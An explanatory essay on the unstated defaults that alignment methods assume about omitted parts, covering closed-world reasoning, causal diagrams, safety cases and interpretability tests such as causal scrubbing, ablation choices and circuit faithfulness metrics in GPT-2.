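# What alignment methods assume about the parts they leave out

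## How can leaving something out amount to a claim?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Its methods all work from partial descriptions. An explanation of a model's behavior covers some of the model's internal parts, a reward scores some features of an outcome, a document on good conduct covers some situations, and a safety assessment covers some dangers. Nobody could write down all the rest. To conclude from a partial description that an explanation is right or a system is safe, researchers have to assume something about what the description leaves out. This assumption is called the default. Researchers often leave it unstated, and the same description can support different conclusions under different defaults.

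Whether an omission amounts to a claim depends on what readers know about how the list was made. If a railway timetable has no 9:40 to Leeds, a traveller concludes that no such train runs, because the railway company sets out to print every train. If a phone directory has no entry for Maria Okafor, nobody concludes that she does not exist, because the phone company prints only the subscribers who agree to it. She may have no landline, or may have asked for an unlisted number.

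### Closed and open worlds

The names for these two readings come from database research. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, asked how a program should answer questions from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats any basic statement it cannot prove from the database as false. Under the open-world assumption, it treats that statement as unknown. In Reiter's airline example, if the database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, one concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities.

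A smaller example of his shows why the assumption is useful. There are four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database has four entries, which say that a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Anyone asked who does not teach B would look at the list and answer c and d. An open-world program returns nobody, since no entry rules out that c or d teaches B. To get the sensible answer, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so people store the positive ones and use the closed-world assumption to fill in the rest. Formally, one adds not-P to the database for every basic statement P that does not follow from it, and the closed-world answers are whatever follows from the enlarged set.

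Reiter wrote that the procedure "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school does not know whether a teaches C, the missing entry no longer means that a does not teach C, but the program still reads it that way. The procedure can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the database holds only the statement "P or Q". Neither P nor Q follows from it alone, so the procedure adds both not-P and not-Q, which together contradict "P or Q". Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of databases without such either-or statements, but people often know that one of two things is true without knowing which. An engineer who knows that one of two parts is faulty, but not which, cannot conclude that both work because neither has been shown to be faulty.

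Nothing in the database shows which reading is right. In a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, Imielinski (1999) called the two readings "equally reasonable" and credited Reiter with making precise what people had assumed about database content without saying so.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a related point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals* (1996), someone hears the puzzle and proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. If told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and when he is told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. No list of exclusions could cover everything he might raise. McCarthy's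 remedy, set out in *Circumscription* (1996), was a formal rule for conjecturing that the stated facts are all the relevant ones.

Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can remove a conclusion. The sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream" contradicts nothing in the puzzle, but it removes the conclusion that the boat is the only way across. How much trust such a conclusion deserves also depends on the setting. Puzzlers share a convention that there is no unmentioned bridge, so they can use it as a rule of inference. For someone standing on a real river bank, McCarthy thought, it is only a hypothesis. He doubted that probabilities would help, because people never consider the sea monster at all, and so don't assign it even a low probability. This is a problem for anyone who assesses risk by assigning a number to each item on a list.

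### What stays the same

The closed-world assumption is a default about which facts hold, and a different default covers what happens to those facts when somebody acts. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered this issue in 1969, and it is now called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: after someone paints an object, it has the new color, and after someone moves an object, it is in the new place. If someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, we can conclude with ordinary logic that it is in the garden, but not what color it is, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its color.

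One can add a rule for each non-effect (moving an object does not change its color, painting it does not change its position), but M actions and N properties require almost M × N extra rules. The usual solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default, called the common sense law of inertia, is also non-monotonic, since learning that someone moved the object into a pot of paint would overturn the conclusion that its color stayed the same. Logicians worked on the details for decades, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

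The philosophical frame problem remains unsolved. A robot might take a cup from a cupboard, record the cup's new location and leave its other records alone. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon's record is now wrong, and it is unclear how the robot could establish that it had finished revising. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also questioned whether most things do stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. This deliberately silly property shows that "most things stay the same" is true only relative to a choice of which properties count, so choosing the vocabulary of a description partly determines what is assumed by default.

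### Missing arrows

Causal diagrams are the clearest case of an omission that amounts to a claim. Such a diagram has a point for each quantity, and an arrow from X to Y if X may affect Y directly, meaning by a route that doesn't pass through the other quantities in the diagram. Leaving out the arrow assumes that X has no direct effect on Y, whereas drawing it still allows the effect to be zero. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015) therefore treats omission as the stronger claim, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) locates a diagram's assumptions in its missing arrows.

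*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) describes an investigator who wants to know the total effect on oat yields of fumigating soil against eelworms. The investigator can't run a randomised trial because the farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody counted. Pearl's diagram has no arrow from the eelworm population before treatment to the yield. Leaving out that arrow expresses the investigator's judgment that early eelworms harm the oats only through later factors, including the eelworms that survive treatment. Pearl calls omissions like this "negative causal assertions". Together, they make it possible to calculate the effect of fumigation without an experiment.

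The diagram also rests on a second default. Each quantity has a disturbance term, which stands for all the factors the investigator chose not to include, and the method assumes that these terms are statistically independent of one another. A factor that influences two quantities breaks this assumption, so it has to go into the diagram. The harm from omitting it depends on which quantities it influences. In the eelworm example, a hidden common cause of the yield and one of the eelworm counts would make the effect impossible to estimate, but the formula would still hold if the yield shared a hidden cause with a different count instead.

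Analysts can therefore search for the omissions that matter. Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*, take a finished diagram, add or reverse arrows, and keep the variants that would change the analysis. Their simplest example has a treatment, an outcome, one measured common cause, and a second common cause that the analyst knows about but left out. It produces five variants: one adds the known omission, one adds a common cause nobody has thought of, and three reverse some of the arrows. The analyst must justify dismissing each variant as negligible or impossible. This is feasible for the known omission, but the unknown common cause stands for a potentially infinite set of mechanisms, and it is hard to see what would fully justify dismissing it.

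### The descriptions that alignment researchers use

A *neural network* is a computer model made of layers of simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that today's general-purpose AI systems are built on such networks. A *component* is any part of a network whose output researchers can measure and replace, such as a single unit (a neuron) or an attention head, which helps the model draw on the relevant parts of its input. Researchers who explain a behavior typically name a few components and leave out a great many.

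A *reward function* is a rule that turns an outcome into a score. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. The score stands in for what the developers want, and if it does so imperfectly, the model can behave in ways nobody intended.

A *behavioral specification* is a document stating how an AI model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. People use these models in so many settings that the writers cannot foresee them all.

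A *threat model* is the set of harmful routes, actors and systems that a safety assessment considers. Assessors build one by looking for a system's weak points and asking how someone could exploit or misuse the system, or how it could otherwise do harm.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and interest in applying it to advanced AI has grown since 2024. They object that the AI versions mostly rest on a closed-world inference, in which a system is judged safe because its developer found nothing wrong at deployment. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers point to the design decisions that make a crash unlikely and testing is one step among many.

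### Eight defaults

The defaults in alignment work are more varied than "false" and "unchanged". These eight recur.

| Default for the omitted part | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The airline database has no entry for a flight, so there is no such flight. |
| Irrelevant | A researcher explains a behavior with twenty components, replaces the outputs of all the others with their outputs on a different input (resampling ablation), and expects the behavior to survive. |
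| Unchanged | Painting a chair leaves it where it was. |
| Of no value | A cleaning robot earns points for dust and none for an unbroken vase. |
| Left to someone's judgment | The office handbook has no rule on dogs, so the manager decides. |
| As bad as possible | An engineer with no data on a bolt designs as if it were the weakest on the market. |
| Statistically independent | An assessor multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards, as if the failure of one made the failure of the other no likelier. |
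| Of negligible risk | An assessor adds up the risks from five listed dangers and reports the sum as the total. |

Some of these assumptions are easy to confuse. The researcher assumes that the components outside the twenty do nothing for this behavior, not that they are absent. "Unchanged" is a prediction about the world, while "of no value" describes what the robot is after. Leaving the vase out of the robot's score gives the robot no reason to steer around it, but doesn't predict that the vase will survive. A definition can also assume independence. Bengio and colleagues define defence-in-depth as several layers of independent safeguards, so that the others hold if one fails, but real safeguards may not be independent. Assuming the worst is the cautious choice, but hardly any system would pass if every unknown counted at its worst.

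### Claim, scope limit or oversight

Sometimes an author leaves something out in order to deny it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described one section of an earlier version of the document as covering every reason for which the company wanted its models to refuse a request. If the section did cover them all, leaving a reason out was a deliberate claim that models should not refuse for that reason.

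At other times, an author is only limiting the scope. A safety case for a chatbot in a hospital's billing office makes no claim about the same chatbot on the wards, so it leaves the chatbot's safety there unknown. But a scope limit can become a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize an influential framework for AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy, arguing that earlier choices in design and training also affect whether deployment is safe. If they are right, anyone who relies on a safety case built on this framework is also assuming, perhaps without meaning to, that those earlier choices can be ignored.

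Sometimes a part is left out because nobody thought of it. Whoever wrote the rule about moving objects had no opinion on pots of paint. Such an omission reflects no judgment, but the method still applies its default to the overlooked part.

Omissions made for different reasons look identical on the page. If a timetable doesn't list the 9:40 service, a traveller cannot tell from the timetable alone whether the service does not run, belongs in another company's timetable, or was left out by a printing error. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as a statement from the author or a record of what the author considered. Courts have developed rules for interpreting what a statute leaves out.

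Four questions follow for any alignment method, and the eelworm diagram shows how one might answer them.

1. What is missing from the description? In Pearl's diagram, among other things, an arrow from early eelworms to the yield.
2. What does the method assume about the missing part? That early eelworms have no direct effect on the oats.
3. Would another assumption change the conclusion? It might: the formula for the effect of fumigation relies on the diagram being right, although it can survive some errors.
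4. How could someone check the assumption? By comparing plots with the same treatment and the same later eelworm counts but different early ones. If the rest of the diagram is right and the arrow is rightly absent, the early counts should make no difference to the yield.

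## What does an interpretability hypothesis say about the parts it omits?

Leaving a component out of an explanation of a neural network's behavior is a claim, like leaving an arrow out of Pearl's diagram, because the explanation holds only if the component doesn't matter for that behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks through their parts, long relied on tests they improvised for each project.

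Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offered a general procedure that requires users to work out what an explanation implies about every part of the model, including the parts it omits. The full procedure never became widely used, but it changed how researchers commonly do *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output to see whether the component matters. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling, one form of ablation, a common choice.

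### A model graph, an interpretation and a correspondence

Causal scrubbing starts from a dataset and a measured behavior, usually the model's average *loss*, a measure of its errors. A hypothesis about that behavior has three parts. The first, G, is a graph of the model's actual computation, in which nodes are calculations and arrows show which results feed into which. The second, I, is a graph of the interpretation, and its nodes are things a person can understand, such as "is the first number above 3?" The third, c, is a correspondence that assigns each node of I to a node of G.

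The map c must send different nodes of I to different nodes of G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the corresponding nodes. G may also contain nodes and arrows that correspond to nothing in I. Redwood Research treats omitting them as a claim that they are unimportant for the behavior.

In one example, a model receives three numbers and has internal nodes A, B and C, which all feed into D. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. The hypothesis has no counterpart for C and no arrow from the third number to A or B. Anyone who proposes it is therefore also claiming that C and the third number make no difference.

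Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues show how to make the omission explicit in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account by the same team. They add the missing nodes to I and give each the same value on every input. The test then treats the enlarged hypothesis exactly as it treated the original.

A part can also be missing because researchers merged it into something larger. Suppose A is forty neurons that they grouped into one node. The hypothesis then specifies what the group represents but not how the neurons produce it. The closed-world assumption from the previous section applies to nodes that c doesn't reach, but the inside of a node that c does reach stays open.

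### The procedure

If the hypothesis is right, many replacements inside the model should be harmless. It should be possible to replace A's output on one input with its output on any other input whose first number is on the same side of 3, and C's output with its output on any input at all. Researchers at Redwood Research describe a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", meaning that they may make any swap it doesn't forbid. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at once.

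1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its correct answer will serve to grade the model's final output.
2. Start at the output and look at each node that feeds into it.
3. If c reaches that node, find all the inputs on which the interpretation gives it the same value as on the reference input. Draw one at random, make it the new reference input for this branch, and repeat the search from there.
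4. If c does not reach the node, draw any input from the dataset and use the node's value on it. All such nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
5. When every branch has reached the model's input, run the computation forward with the values assembled in this way.
6. Do this for many reference inputs and average the loss.

If the reference input in the example above is (5, 6, 7), D should represent "yes". For D, the algorithm might replace this input with (2, 9, 1), which also has a number above 3 in the first two places. On (2, 9, 1), A should represent "no" and B "yes", so A might get its value from (1, 7, 8) and B from (6, 4, 0). C can get its value from any input, such as (0, 0, 5). The second and third numbers in A's input may come from yet another input. The model now computes D from pieces of several unrelated inputs, and if the hypothesis is right, the answer is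 still "yes".

The researchers score a hypothesis by comparing three losses. M is the intact model's loss, S is the loss after scrubbing, and R is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the model's outputs, so that any connection between them is due to chance.

Loss recovered = (R − S) / (R − M) × 100%

A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one no better than shuffling scores 0%. Scores can fall outside this range. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

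Their first test case illustrates the warning with a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A hypothesis about two of its attention heads and their inputs recovered 88% of the loss, and a more detailed one that also covered a third head's inputs recovered 72%. R was 4.30 in this experiment, because shuffling a confident model's answers leaves many of them confidently wrong, so even 72% corresponds to a scrubbed loss of 1.22. That is more than twice the loss of a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, which would have been 0.57 because 26% of the strings were balanced.

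### What zero, mean and resampling ablation assert

Step 4 uses *resampling ablation*, which replaces an omitted node's output with its output on another input drawn at random. Researchers had more often used *zero ablation*, which sets the output to 0, or *mean ablation*, which sets it to its average over the dataset. All three test whether a component matters, but each uses a different definition of "doesn't matter".

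A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model outputs a + b, and the correct answer is a + 3. Across inputs, b varies independently of a, with mean 3 and variance 1. A researcher's hypothesis includes a but omits b. To compute percentages, suppose also that a has variance 4, so the shuffled loss is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

| Rule | Value used for b | What the rule asserts about b | Squared loss | Loss recovered |
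|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | b | Nothing | 1 | 100% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | The model does as well without it | 9 | 0% |
| Mean ablation | 3 | At most its average level matters | 0 | 112.5% |
| Resampling ablation | b from another input | Its usual spread may matter, but not which value goes with which input | 1 | 100% |

The same omission can therefore look very harmful, helpful, or neutral, and all three results are correct. Deleting b greatly increases the loss because the model needs the 3 that b supplies on average. Holding b at 3 improves the model because b's variation causes all its errors. Exchanging b's values between inputs leaves the average loss unchanged because b carries no information about the correct answer.

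Redwood Research argued that when researchers leave a component out of a hypothesis, they usually mean that its outputs need to look normal but contain nothing relevant about the input at hand. They can't mean that nothing in the model uses the outputs at all, because replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck almost any real model. Resampling matches the first claim closely, since it keeps the usual range of values but breaks their link to the input.

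The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes another rule, *optimal ablation*, which uses whichever constant gives the ablated model its lowest loss. In the example that constant is 3, the same as the mean, but in other models the two can differ.

### Objections to zero and mean ablation

Chan and colleagues objected that zero and mean ablation both test a slightly different model from the one researchers want to explain, which can go wrong in three ways.

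The value that replaces a component's output may be one the component never produces. For instance, if the outputs lie on a ring, their average falls in the empty middle. Nothing in training determined how the rest of the network should respond to such a value, so its response reveals little about how the network normally works.

Ablation's effect on measured performance can also be arbitrary. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when a certain component is set to its average, even though that component is irrelevant on the data. Mean ablation then worsens the score on examples where the model tends to guess too high, which makes the component look useful, and improves the score where the model tends to guess too low.

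Finally, replacing an output with a constant removes variation that the model may rely on. They illustrate this with a model that has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and was trained with *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, M3 takes over and does almost as well. Suppose M2's average output is 0. Ablating M2 with zero or the mean then reproduces the condition in which M3 learned to take over, so performance holds up and M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling instead replaces M2's output with one from a different input. Because that output looks normal, M3 stays inactive and performance drops, which reveals M2's role.

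Real language models do have backups, although Chan and colleagues called this example somewhat unrealistic. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes components that have little effect while the main circuit for a task is intact but become important once it is removed. The paper's method removes the main circuit, looks for components whose importance has risen, and adds them to the explanation. A list of the components that matter in the intact model would omit these backups, which would be correct only while the main circuit is intact.

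### Replacing omitted parts together or separately

If a hypothesis leaves out several components, researchers who resample them must also choose whether to take all their values from the same random input or use a separate random input for each.

Suppose that, on every input, one omitted component adds some amount to the output and another subtracts the same amount. If both take their values from the same input, they cancel and the output doesn't change. If they take them from different inputs, the output is off by the difference. Using the same input for both therefore tests the claim that their combined effect doesn't matter, while using different inputs tests the stronger claim that the relation between them doesn't matter either.

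Separate draws can also make a hypothesis look too good. Suppose we rewrite b in the a + b model as b/2 + b/2, which doesn't change what the model computes. Drawing the two halves together still gives a squared loss of 1, but drawing them separately lowers it to ¼ + ¼ = ½, because independent errors partly average out. The omission now seems to improve the model, although only the way the model is written has changed.

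In the parenthesis experiment, one version of the hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss. The figure rose to 84% when the researchers split the input to one attention head into several terms and drew them from different strings. Mixing the terms had diluted stray evidence that a string was unbalanced, so the researchers concluded that the better score was not legitimate.

Chan and colleagues consider the various ways of drawing inputs to be reasonable tests of subtly different hypotheses. Their default is a compromise in which omitted nodes that feed into the same node share an input and other omitted nodes get separate ones. They decided against drawing a separate input for every omitted node because the result would depend on how finely one divides the model into nodes, as it does with the two halves of b. They also thought that the pieces reaching the model should keep some of their usual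 correlations, though they weren't sure which ones matter. The choice of nodes fixes part of the default before anyone runs a test, as the choice of properties does in the frame problem.

### The maximum-entropy theorem

A theorem in the same work describes what the procedure assumes once the nodes are fixed. It uses an expanded version of the model with a separate copy of the input for every path from input to output. These copies are identical in an ordinary run but differ in a scrubbed run, where the algorithm determines their distribution. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a distribution is.

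Chan and colleagues prove that scrubbing preserves what the hypothesis names, in that the values entering each node of the interpretation occur together in the same proportions as in an ordinary run. They also prove that scrubbing produces the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies this condition. If the number of possible inputs is finite, that distribution is unique.

The proof works backward from the output. Take a node with incoming values x and outgoing value y, and let z stand for the values on the other branches. Because x determines y, their entropies H satisfy

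H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − K,

where K is the information that x and z share once y is known. The preserved proportions fix H(x) and H(y). The previous step of the proof has already shown that H(y, z) is as large as it can be. That leaves K, which cannot be negative, so the total is highest when K is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero, because the algorithm picks x by looking only at y and ignoring the other branches.

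Causal scrubbing assumes by default that the parts of the model share no information beyond what the hypothesis implies. This is a closed-world assumption about correlations. Just as Reiter's program treats every unlisted flight as nonexistent, scrubbing treats every unlisted correlation as unnecessary to the model.

### Path patching

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) simplified the method. A hypothesis in path patching is only a list of important paths through the network, with no claim about what any node represents. To test it, researchers give the listed paths a reference input and all other paths a counterfactual input. They average the change in output across pairs of inputs, divide it by the average change when every path receives the counterfactual input, and subtract the result from 1 to get the proportion explained.

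Zero, mean and resampling ablation all fit this scheme as different choices of counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were more definite than the earlier work about joint and separate draws, and used a single counterfactual input for all the omitted paths. Splitting an unimportant node into parts that add up to the original then leaves the parts unimportant together, which avoids the problem with the two halves of b. Sharing an input also suits networks in which several components do the same job. If three components compute the same thing and feed into an average, a shared input will produce a normal value, while three different inputs may produce a value that never normally occurs in the network.

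Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main test concerned *induction*, a model's tendency to continue a repeated phrase as it went the first time. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan". In the standard minimal account, one attention head keeps track of the previous word fragment, and a later head uses this information to find and copy the continuation. In a two-layer model, a hypothesis with only the paths in this account explained 28.2% of the effect of the two heads responsible for induction. The researchers then added back some of the omitted paths. Some let the heads use several recent word fragments instead of one, and others let one head repeat earlier words regardless of what came before them. The final version explained 73.5%. The first hypothesis included real parts of the mechanism, but it was inaccurate because it implied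 that the omitted paths didn't matter.

The choice of counterfactual inputs also matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", and looked for heads that use the particular number. The model normally continues with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they added random noise to the input of one head, but was 88.0% when they gave that head a prompt with a different number instead. They suspect that the head helps the model recognize that the prompt contains a number. The second test could not detect this role because every counterfactual prompt also contained a number. A head can therefore help the model detect a number without affecting which number it detects, and the dataset determines which of these roles a researcher is testing.

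### False hypotheses that pass

A hypothesis can pass these tests even if it is wrong about a part it omits. The simplest cause is that errors cancel out in the average. For example, a model might add up a list of numbers but always overshoot by 2. The last number on the list is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the hypothesis falsely claims that the model ignores it. Resampling that number leaves the error at 2 for half the answers, raises it to 4 for a quarter and lowers it to 0 for a quarter. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers all of the loss.

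Looking at individual examples reveals the mistake, since half the answers have changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend measures that compare the two outputs input by input. The earlier team chose the average because a model's behavior may be partly noise, and an input-by-input comparison would require the hypothesis to explain the noise too. In the a + b model, resampling b leaves the average loss at 1 but changes nearly every individual answer. Whether that counts against the hypothesis depends on whether the hypothesis was meant to explain the model's average performance or its particular answers.

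When a hypothesis ignores a correlation, scrubbing can even raise the model's score. In an example from the appendix to the main *Causal scrubbing* post, a model has to guess a bit that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. A false hypothesis claims that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing may then replace a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct in the hard round. This happens half the time, which raises the average score in hard rounds from 0 to 5.

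Maximum entropy therefore doesn't guarantee a severe test. One remedy suggested in the appendix is to let an adversary add details to a hypothesis, such as a requirement that two omitted parts take their values from the same input. If some addition changes the predicted score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would deal with the hard rounds, but the team had no solution for cases where the adversary wants to divide the model in a way that is incompatible with the original graph.

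Redundant components cause another problem. Suppose five identical components vote and the majority decides. A hypothesis that names any three of them passes perfectly, because those three settle the outcome. The other two do exactly the same work, so it is odd to call them unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that their score measures whether the named paths are sufficient, not whether the list is complete.

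The remaining problem is vagueness. A hypothesis with a single node for "adds up the four numbers" passes whether the model adds them from left to right or from right to left, so someone who had one order in mind might take the result as confirmation. But the hypothesis covers only the node's output, so the test neither confirms nor refutes a particular order. A researcher who wants to test the order can add nodes for the intermediate sums, and scrubbing will then penalize a wrong order. This works as long as researchers keep a record of which nodes they have made claims about. That is easy to forget when there is one obvious way to do a calculation, and readers will tend to assume that the model does it that way. These records don't help with errors that cancel, because in that case the hypothesis made a clear but wrong claim about the omitted number.

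### Use in 2025 and 2026

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later said that it had attracted little follow-up because it is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field don't care much about checking whether explanations are faithful. He thought the explanations really were bad, and the results helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research. He also had doubts about the scores, writing, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Another researcher replied that people had used the method with some success on very small models.

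Surveys still recommend causal scrubbing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it as one of two popular ways to check causal claims about circuits. Researchers also adapt it to narrower questions. *The Key Handoff* (2026) tested which information in an internal state produced an effect when the state was transplanted from one prompt into another in three hybrid language models. The researchers replaced the state with others that shared only the lookup key, only the answer or only the row in a table. The effect survived only when the key stayed the same. They had registered the test's criteria in advance.

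Others accept a weaker standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on networks trained to have very few connections, which makes their circuits easier to read. It draws heavily on causal scrubbing but tests its circuits with mean ablation, arguing that this loses relatively little in practice. It acknowledges that the circuits are not fully faithful by the stricter standard. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, uses zero ablation, setting everything outside a proposed circuit to zero to see whether the circuit can produce the behavior alone. The a + b example suggests that the same circuit might get a different result in each of these projects. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such assumptions, including the assumption that a circuit covers every causal pathway.

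The most demanding recent definition of "unimportant" comes from work that splits a network's weights, the strengths of its connections, into small components. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the output should stay the same no matter which of the components that are unimportant on a given input one removes, whether fully or partly. Fifty such components can be removed in more than a quadrillion combinations, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which sets the same requirement, tests random combinations and others that an optimizer has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The causal scrubbing team had wanted an adversarial test of this kind.

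## When has the treatment of omitted parts decided an interpretability finding?

The choice of ablation has also changed conclusions about trained networks, not just about the toy a + b model. The best-documented case is a *circuit* in GPT-2 small, meaning a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular behavior.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the *logit difference*, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score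 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, the researchers used mean ablation on every head outside it, because zero ablation had given noisy results.

They also chose to average over sentences with three unrelated names. Every sentence of the task repeats one name, so an average over the task's own sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, and the omitted heads would have kept supplying part of the answer. With this default, the circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's, giving it a *faithfulness* of 87%, which means that the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

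The default applied only to attention heads, while the model's other main layers, the MLPs, ran as usual. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The 87% is therefore the result for 26 heads plus every MLP, and what the MLPs contribute remains unexplained.

Wang and colleagues did not rely on faithfulness alone, because a simpler circuit with fewer heads scored about as well. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the heads were random or formed a natural group. But a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

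### The same circuit under other defaults

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested this circuit in different ways. They had compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

Ablating a node replaces a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces it for a single recipient. The indirect-object hypothesis specifies which heads feed which, so it is a hypothesis about edges. The original test ablated nodes, so it left every connection among the 26 heads working, including those the hypothesis omits.

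Tests also differ in how they handle tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. The hypothesis assigns each head to particular token positions in the sentence, and a test can either use those assignments or treat all positions alike.

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower (statistically clear for nodes, not for edges) |
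| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage per sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The version with edges and specified positions matches the hypothesis best, and its median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues think this result would have made the original team much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

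### How a circuit can score above 100%

The score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so it can exceed 100%. Suppose the circuit contributes 5 to the logit difference and everything else contributes −1. The full model's logit difference is then 4. If ablation sets everything else to a neutral value, the circuit's logit difference is 5, for a score of 125%. Mean ablation also produced a result above 100% in the a + b model, where holding b at its average recovered 112.5% of the loss.

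Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the correct name's score, and guessed that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. They included both heads in the circuit, but other parts of the network may have the same effect. A score of 125% is evidence against the hypothesis that the omitted parts don't affect the behavior, even though it exceeds 100%.

The order of averaging can inflate the score as well. If the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging the differences first gives 2 divided by 2.005, or just under 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 10,000%, which average more than 5,000%. Some of the actual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the middle half of the sentences had scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model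 on average partly because its overshoots on some sentences offset its shortfalls on others.

More recently, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. It used a stricter faithfulness formula, which subtracts the score of an empty circuit from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so that a circuit gets no credit for what the ablated network does anyway. Under mean ablation, the indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Three circuits found by algorithms for the same task reproduced at most 41.7%, although all four preserved at least 97.3% of the model's correct choices. These circuits explain GPT-2's correct answers much better than its errors. This isn't true of every circuit. One for completing the documentation of Python functions reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6%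 of the correct answers.

### When the answer key assumes a different default

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny networks that a compiler called Tracr builds from a program. One of these networks computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are x. A connection in it carries the position numbers needed for this calculation.

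Position numbers are the same for every input. Resampling replaces the number 5 at the fifth position with the number 5 from another string, so nothing changes and the connection carrying it looks irrelevant. Zero ablation removes the number, and the network fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

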